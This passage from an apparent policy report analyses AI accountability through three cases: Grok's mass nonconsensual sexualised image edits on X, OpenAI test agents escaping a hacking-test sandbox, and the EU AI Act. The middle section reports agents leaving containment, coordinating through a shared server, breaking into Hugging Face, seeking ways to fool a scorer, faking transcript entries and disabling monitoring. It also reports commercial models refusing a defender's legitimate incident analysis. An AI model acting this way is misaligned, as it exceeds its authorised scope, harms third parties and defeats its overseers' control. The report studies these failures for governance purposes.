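The seventh property is that an AI system does not make sexual images of real people without their consent. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Elon Musk owned both X and xAI, so he controlled the model that made the images, the application that took the requests and the platform where the images spread.

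In most of the earlier cases, one firm lacked information or control that another firm had. But divided ownership can't be the only cause of safety gaps, because the Grok case happened even though one firm held the model, the app and the platform.

### How many images Grok made

Users could ask Grok's public account on X to edit an image, sometimes in a reply to another person's photo, and Grok posted the result publicly. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the photo-editing feature to 29 December 2025. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

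The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Applying that share to all 4.6 million gives about 3 million sexualised images, including images of men, women and children.

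CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. It based that figure on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could change it by about 20% in either direction, compared with about 1% for the total of 3 million.

The larger uncertainty is whether the people shown had agreed to the edits. CCDH did not assess this, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so the 3 million may include pictures that adults requested of themselves. Every sexualized image of a child is a breach, regardless of consent.

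The Guardian described a sample of roughly 500 posts from a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin, which provides better evidence on consent. Nearly three-quarters of the posts were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample is small, but it suggests that such requests were common.

### What X changed, and when

X's safety team first responded on 3 January. It blamed the users who had prompted Grok to make illegal images and warned that X could suspend them, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The company later changed the product in two steps.

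| Date | What the company did | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Offered a feature for altering real photos | Ask for sexualised edits |
| 3 January | Threatened to suspend users who requested illegal images | Ask for sexualised edits, at the risk of suspension |
| 9 January | Limited the feature to paying users | Ask for sexualised edits, if they paid |
| 14 January | Announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Use the separate Grok app |

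CCDH's estimate implies an average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day. At that rate, Grok would have made about 1.6 million of them between X's first statement and the limit to paying users.

According to ForkLog, X hoped that the payment requirement would make people who misused Grok accountable. A payment record can help X or the police trace someone after Grok has made an image, but by then the image may already be public. The record also doesn't show whether the person in the photograph agreed.

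The block of 14 January dealt with the images themselves. X said it applied to all users, including paying ones, according to DW. But it covered only Grok's account on X and not the standalone Grok app, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. For the app, X promised only a geoblock, which would disable such edits for users in countries where they are illegal. Neither restriction applied to people using the app elsewhere.

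Reporters who tested the app that evening could still use a free account to make revealing images of a person in a bikini, according to techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned multiple reports that the block on X was not working yet either.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still available on Grok's platform.

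### What a model can know about consent

Suppose a woman uploads a photo of herself and asks Grok to show her in a bikini. A former classmate then copies the same photo from her profile and makes the same request. The model receives the same photo and the same words both times, but only the second request violates her consent. Better training would not help the model tell the requests apart, because neither the photo nor the wording shows whether she consented.

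The developer can avoid this problem by enforcing a broader property that the model can detect more easily. X did this when it blocked edits that put any real person in revealing clothing, whether or not the person had agreed. The woman in the example loses a feature she wanted, but that seems minor compared with the harm to people who never agreed.

A broader rule still needs a reliable filter, and filters on requests and outputs can fail, as they did in the case of the talking bear. If demand stayed at 273,000 sexualised images a day, a filter that stopped 99% of them would let through about 2,700. The developer could also filter the training data, but pictures of people in swimwear are common in advertising and holiday photos, and removing them all would make the model worse at producing many harmless images.

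Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people when users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A model usually doesn't know whether the subject consented, but these users had told it, so Grok could have refused without any data from the platform. Refusing only such requests would help only briefly, though, because users would soon learn to leave the admission out.

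### What the platform could see

A social network belongs to the application layer because it deals directly with users, but it has information that a standalone chatbot lacks. X knew which account had posted a photo, which account had asked Grok to alter it and who had complained.

In some of the posts that The Guardian described, users replied to women's selfies by asking Grok to remove the women's clothing. X could have made Grok refuse to alter a photo of a person unless the request came from the account that posted the photo. X could also have asked the poster for permission before publishing an edit.

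Neither check would prove consent. The classmate could save the woman's photo and post it from his own account, and the person who posts a group photo can't consent for everyone in it. But the checks would have stopped the simplest form of abuse, in which a stranger replies to a woman's photo and the altered version appears beneath it, and they would have inconvenienced honest users very little.

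X could also remove images from its own site after Grok posted them, but it could not recover copies that people had already saved or posted elsewhere. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on 15 January, a day after X announced the block.

Human reviewers could not have checked every image Grok posted. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. At one second per image, three people would each have needed about 45 hours a day to keep up during the nine days that The New York Times examined. The only realistic options were automatic checks or a simpler product.

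### What common ownership changed

Common ownership made the breach easier to stop, because X and xAI could change Grok without asking an outside supplier. Anthropic, by contrast, needed AWS to withdraw Fable 5 from Bedrock, and OpenAI could not prevent Kumma from using another developer's model. X and xAI announced the block 16 days after the feature appeared, which suggests they could have launched the feature with it in place.

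Common ownership also removed a source of pressure. OpenAI, which had its own reputation to protect, suspended Kumma's maker the day after PIRG's report, though the suspension had limits. No outside model developer could cut off the Grok application, and the platform that received the complaints had the same owner as the model.

Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. xAI also faces accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and lacked standard safeguards. These are still accusations, but the public record of what X did and when shows that the company had effective controls but used them late.

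X assessed its risks as if Grok were separate, although both had the same owner. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although Grok was part of X's service or closely related to it. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The accountability horizon usually arises because a firm lacks information about other firms, but X left out a product it could examine.

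This case shows that divided ownership isn't the only cause of gaps, though one case can't show whether integrated firms generally do better or worse than separate ones. The next case, OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents, also took place largely within one firm's control.

### App stores and national blocks

No separate supplier could intervene, so the remaining pressure came from outside the chain that made the images. US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked the heads of Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The senators argued that the images violated the stores' terms of service.

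The senators' letter could not force Apple and Google to remove the app. The companies could have stopped distributing it, which would have made it harder for new users to install, but X's website and most copies already on people's phones would have kept working. A store also can't easily remove one feature from an app, so removing X would have affected everyone who used it for other things.

Some governments blocked access to Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A national block can stop ordinary users without the company's help, but it doesn't stop people in other countries from altering photos of that country's citizens. Users can also get around a national block, or X's own geoblock, by connecting through a server abroad.

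### Regulators in Britain, the EU and California

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom can demand information and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. These powers appear in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

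In February, Ofcom also announced its own audit of X and Grok that would use accounts its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties over illegal content, after X fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X by then, and it planned another update before the end of the year.

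Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties on illegal content that can apply when Grok posts an illegal image on X, because other users may see it, but generally do not apply when someone makes the same image privately in the Grok app. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images in this case. It could consider only whether the service had adequate age checks for pornography.

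Two other parts of British law apply more widely. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened an investigation of X and xAI that covers Grok's development as well as its use. Since 6 February it has also been illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The authorities can therefore pursue a user they can identify, even when no platform is involved.

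The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether X should have submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The Commission can demand information, inspect the company and impose temporary measures, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treated the outcome as still open.

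A Commission decision on Grok may not end the matter, because X could challenge any penalty in court. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other breaches of the DSA, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court, and the US Justice Department has applied to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

California's attorney general instead opened an investigation of xAI, the model's developer, by mid-January. An investigation of the developer can cover images that never appear on X, so it avoids the gap in Ofcom's powers.

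The EU has since added a rule that also applies to the developer. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act bans systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. A developer can adopt these without knowing whether each person consented, so the model layer can do what the rule requires.

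Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of "nudification" apps. App stores therefore have to answer to a regulator for these apps, whereas in January the senators could only ask for their help.

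Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not finished enforcing the DSA. But the DSA case concerns X's duties as a platform, so the new ban is useful against standalone apps that never publish an image.

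### Answers for the model and application layers

1. **What can the firm see?** The model receives a photo and a request but usually can't tell whether the person shown has consented. X can also see who posted the photo, who asked for the edit and who complained.
2. **What can it do?** xAI can refuse all sexualised edits of real people. X can remove images and suspend users, but it can't retrieve copies saved elsewhere.
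3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** In January, switching to the separate Grok app was enough. A check on who posted a photo would fail if the user copied it and posted it again.
4. **Who else must cooperate?** X and xAI needed no other firm to block the edits. If they won't act, regulators, courts or app stores must make them, and to allow edits only with consent they would have to ask the person in the photo.

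## Keeping agents inside their test environment: the Hugging Face break-in

The eighth property is that AI agents act only within the systems assigned to them. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, agents running on those models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no part in the test. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and managed the computers, so it didn't depend on another firm to contain the agents.

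The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so most of the evidence about those safeguards comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

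### How the agents got out

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw that it has to use to retrieve a secret code, called a flag. Each agent should have worked alone in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal server. They discovered they could also use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed.

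According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face acknowledged in a statement that the agents also accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

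Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the assigned programs. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for private data on Hugging Face that would show them how to fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

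METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and roughly 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are rough because METR did not check the classifications in detail. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for its analysis.

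OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the attack as a search for answers. If METR is right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking it.

### The events of 19 July

Agents also broke into OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reports that on 19 July the agents took control of a machine that ran the shared server and moved from there into connected systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

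In a separate test run that day, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent was therefore not enough to undo a breach.

OpenAI says that these events did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face and that neither incident affected its customers' data.

### Who noticed first

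Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the attack three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents they were. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was among the victims. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in only on 20 July, when it reported some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

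OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving much earlier, however. The table combines its account with those of METR and Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team | None reported |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared server and scanned the research network | OpenAI's monitoring tool | On-call staff let the test continue |
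| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found Hugging Face credentials | No alert reported | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access |
| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the test |

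The staff who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of this. Information can therefore fail to reach the people who need it within a company as well as between companies.

### Network isolation

Network controls can check where a connection is going and block it. On 9 July, OpenAI's controls stopped an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet. The agent then went through the shared server. Because that server could fetch material from outside, the sandbox was only as secure as the server.

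OpenAI had repaired the server before testing resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again just after midnight through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI has since removed the server from this environment and is adding a second, independent set of network controls.

### Permissions and credentials

Permissions limit what an agent can do on a system it can reach. Separate credentials for each agent also show which agent did what. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the shared server, and in May these let them post messages without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI withdrew the shared credentials in July, but agents could still leave messages through the access they needed to install software.

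OpenAI had no control over the Hugging Face credentials that the agents found online. Hugging Face could revoke them, but until it did, an agent using them could look like the account's owner.

### Monitoring the agents

OpenAI's security tool detected unusual activity on the network, but people had to decide whether to stop the test. In June they let it continue. On 19 July they began stopping it about five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had read the stored secrets.

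The agents' written reasoning would have been more informative, because many agents acknowledged in it that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI had mainly monitored this reasoning in its internal coding work, not in research tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

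An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Agents may also interfere with the records a monitor reads. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all were small, obvious tests. A monitor is safer if the agents can't reach it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent if it tries to leave its sandbox.

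### The models' training

Training can make an agent less inclined to leave its sandbox, but it can't detect or block an attempt. In this case, OpenAI's training probably made the problem worse. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using systems outside their task, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run.

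Some agents hesitated on ethical grounds, and at least one refused to take part. But METR found that these concerns rarely changed what agents did, and it found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Clearer instructions might have helped. When OpenAI repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. But a hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven attackers, and a single agent had found the Hugging Face credentials. The limits of alignment training, discussed in the Kimi case, are another reason not to rely on the model alone.

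### Hugging Face's own defences

Hugging Face could see activity on its own systems, and its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, but the agents had a weekend to spread before the company cut them off. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine, so the attack was fading before Hugging Face ended it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

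Hugging Face then needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish Hugging Face from an attacker and blocked requests that contained the attackers' commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers.

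Hugging Face had no contract that let it supervise OpenAI's test, so it had no right to inspect the sandbox, be told about the June alert or demand a pause. It could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could have kept the agents from reaching them.

### Why containment suits infrastructure

A connection from a sandbox to Hugging Face is a breach whether the agent is trying to steal answers, help another agent or report a bug. Network controls can therefore detect it by checking the destination against a list of permitted ones. Containment is more like a chip's location than consent to an altered photograph, because the infrastructure has the information that defines a breach. The end-to-end argument therefore gives no reason to leave enforcement to the model or the application.

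This approach works best for tests like ExploitGym, where agents can work without outside access. A developer could copy the necessary software into each sandbox in advance and cut every other connection.

But strict isolation can make some tasks impossible. In May, an agent in training needed files from the internet that it couldn't reach, and it tried to break into the shared server to get them. So developers also need to check that agents can complete their tasks with what is in the sandbox.

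### When agents need outside access

Many useful agents can't work in a closed sandbox. An agent that books flights has to reach airlines' websites, and an office assistant has to send email. Once a firm allows these connections, it has to judge what the agent does with them, so a list of permitted destinations is no longer enough.

METR describes an agent that had access to someone's email credentials and considered asking a researcher for a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. If an office assistant with permission to send email wrote the same message, a network control would treat it like any other email.

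Blycha and colleagues make the related legal point that technical controls can limit which resources an agent reaches without settling what authority it acts under. The firm deploying the agent is better placed to say what it has authorised. It can give the agent narrow permissions and require approval for risky actions.

OpenAI's coding product has a feature of this kind, in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permission. OpenAI says that in early experiments this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. The reviewer has to interpret the agent's actions, so it can make mistakes that are impossible with a closed connection.

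### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. The complaint also says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

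California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI developed its agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (quoted in Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

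OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, which suggests the problem is widespread. But this also helps California's case, because a known problem is easier to foresee. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account of the June alert supports the claim that it had warning signs, though the court will have to decide whether its response broke the law.

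California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Such an order could give the public some of the control over OpenAI's testing that Hugging Face lacked, but it would come after the harm.

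### Answers for the cloud and model layers

1. **What can the firm see?** OpenAI, which managed the computers as well as the models, could see the agents' connections and written reasoning, but it did not adequately monitor the reasoning in these tests. Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems.
2. **What can it do?** OpenAI can close connections, withdraw credentials and stop a test. Hugging Face can remove intruders from its systems but can't stop the agents from running.
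3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** The agents twice found a way out through the shared server. A sandbox with no outside connections is much harder to leave, but an agent that needs outside access can misuse it.
4. **Who else must cooperate?** Software makers must fix flaws in any shared services, and users must keep their credentials private. Developers and victims must quickly share what they know, so that the developer can stop the agents responsible.

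## Dividing the legal duty between model developer and application firm: the EU AI Act

The ninth property is that for each harm, some firm is both legally responsible and able to act. OpenAI could suspend the maker of a talking toy bear but not choose the bear's next model. The toymaker could filter the bear's answers but had no way to retrain OpenAI's model. A law that made either firm responsible for everything would hold it liable for things it could not change.

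The EU's AI Act divides duties by each firm's role. It has been in force since August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July, postponing many of the duties and rewriting the rules on what firms must tell one another.

### Three roles and their duties

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software company uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system in the course of their work. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, the software company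 is the provider of the tool, and the supermarket chain is the tool's deployer.

| Role | Firm in the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Software company | Manage risks, test and document the system, allow for human oversight, and correct, disable or recall a faulty system |
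| Deployer of a high-risk system | Supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it if it becomes dangerous |

A system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Most chatbots meet neither condition, so their makers mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

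Model developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of smaller models must provide documentation, but the Act does not require their models to meet a particular level of safety.

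The supermarket must also report any serious incident it discovers, first to the software company and then to the authorities. The software company can then learn about incidents with its product in use that it might otherwise miss, but only those the supermarket recognises.

The Act defines no role for chip makers. A cloud provider that resells a finished system counts as a distributor and has a few duties if the system is high-risk. But the definition of a distributor mentions only systems, so it is unclear what duties a service like Amazon Bedrock has when it passes on a model alone.

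The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An escape like the agents' break-in at Hugging Face might therefore fall outside the Act if the model was unreleased.

### When a customer becomes a provider

A firm can take on a provider's duties without building anything from scratch. Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

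- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the supermarket used an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, the third condition would apply. The supermarket would then have all the duties of the software company in the first example, including risk management and technical documentation, and the chatbot's maker would no longer count as the provider of that system.

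A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. The size and cost of the change are irrelevant, so rewriting one line of a system prompt could qualify if it removed a safeguard that the assessment relied on.

### What the first provider must hand over

The supermarket would have trouble documenting a chatbot that another company built. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to help when a customer takes over its role. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, warn of known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing.

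The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use might be enough. If the supermarket ignored that sentence, it would still be answerable, but it would have no right under this provision to the information it needed. This is reasonable when a customer disregards a real warning, but less so if every supplier routinely adds the sentence, because firms that want to build high-risk systems would then struggle to find a supplier that had to help them.

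Under a separate rule, a firm that supplies a component, including a model, for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, access and help the provider needs to comply fully. Makers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even when they publish the weights. A developer like Moonshot can't negotiate with everyone who downloads its model, so it would presumably have to rely on a standard licence and public documentation.

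The Omnibus added both rules to the list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines give suppliers a reason to cooperate, but how much they will disclose is uncertain because the Act also protects trade secrets. A developer could plausibly argue that details of its training data are secret, even if those details would help explain a failure.

### The one-third guideline

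Article 25 covers changes to systems, but the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a different test for changes to general-purpose models. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

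For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the line is:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took, and that model poses systemic risk, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴). The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first. Those that do have duties only for their modification, so they don't have to document the whole model.

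Weakening a model's safeguards takes far less. Training uses roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 500 billion weights on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or a million tokens in all:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is less than one three-millionth of the threshold, and one H100 could supply that much compute in about two hours if memory were not a limit. An attacker may need fewer than 1,000 examples, since ten were enough in the experiment described in the Kimi case.

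A modifier this far below the threshold would not normally have a model provider's duties. The original developer has those duties for the model it released, but can't control altered copies of open weights. If the modifier sold a system built on the altered model, it would still be a provider, and the bans on certain uses would apply to it. But if it only published the altered weights, there might be no firm with a duty to test them.

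The guideline measures the modifier's effort, whereas the test for high-risk systems depends on the effect of the change. Effort is easier to measure, and a low threshold would burden thousands of small firms that fine-tune models for harmless reasons, such as giving a chatbot a friendlier tone. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant.

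A better trigger might combine the two. A modifier could repeat a standard safety test after fine-tuning and take on further duties if the score dropped sharply. Testing would cost little compared with documenting a model, but the result can depend on which test the modifier chooses.

### Which duties apply now

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the Omnibus give the following dates.

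| Duty | Applies from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
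| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the duties to help a new provider and to agree terms in writing don't apply yet either. Until they do, the software company has to rely on its contract and on the model developer's general duty to inform firms that build on its model, which already applies.

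The postponement followed delays in writing technical standards, which tell firms in detail how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. That is fair of the new dates, but the rules on passing information to customers are a real improvement, because a firm that withholds what its customer needs will risk a fine.

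Because of the delay, the Act does not yet require the maker of a toy like the Kumma bear to test it before sale. It might from August 2028, if the toy counts as high-risk. That depends on whether a failure of its chatbot would endanger children's health and safety and on whether toy-safety law requires an outside assessment. General toy-safety law applies in the meantime.

### Two regulators for one product

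Enforcement is also split between the Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most systems built on them. If the hiring tool discriminated against older applicants, a national authority could investigate the software company but would need the AI Office to examine the model.

The Omnibus removes this division when the same corporate group makes both the model and the system, and when the system is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office then supervises both, and it can enter premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties. Grok on X would qualify. For products like the hiring tool, regulators have much the same accountability horizon as the firms they supervise.

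The new ban on intimate images shows how a law can match each firm's duties to what it knows. The provider's duty, described in the Grok case, concerns safeguards that it can test itself. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, and it knows its own purpose without inspecting the model.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that regulating only the application firm can make the product less safe than no regulation at all. A legislator might nonetheless prefer this approach, since the application firm knows how people will use the product.

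Their basic model has a regulator, a developer and an application firm, which act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the application firm or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer gets a share *δ*.
3. The developer brings the technology to safety level *a*, at a cost of *c*₀*a*².
4. The application firm raises it to a final level *s*, at a cost of *c*₁(*s* − *a*)².
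5. The product earns revenue of *rs*, so a safer product earns more.

Either firm can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

Developer: *δrs* − *c*₀*a*²

Application firm: (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *a*)²

Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, the application firm adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost the firm more than it would earn. Each unit of the developer's effort therefore makes the final product one unit safer. The developer also contributes 0.25, which brings the product's safety level to 0.50.

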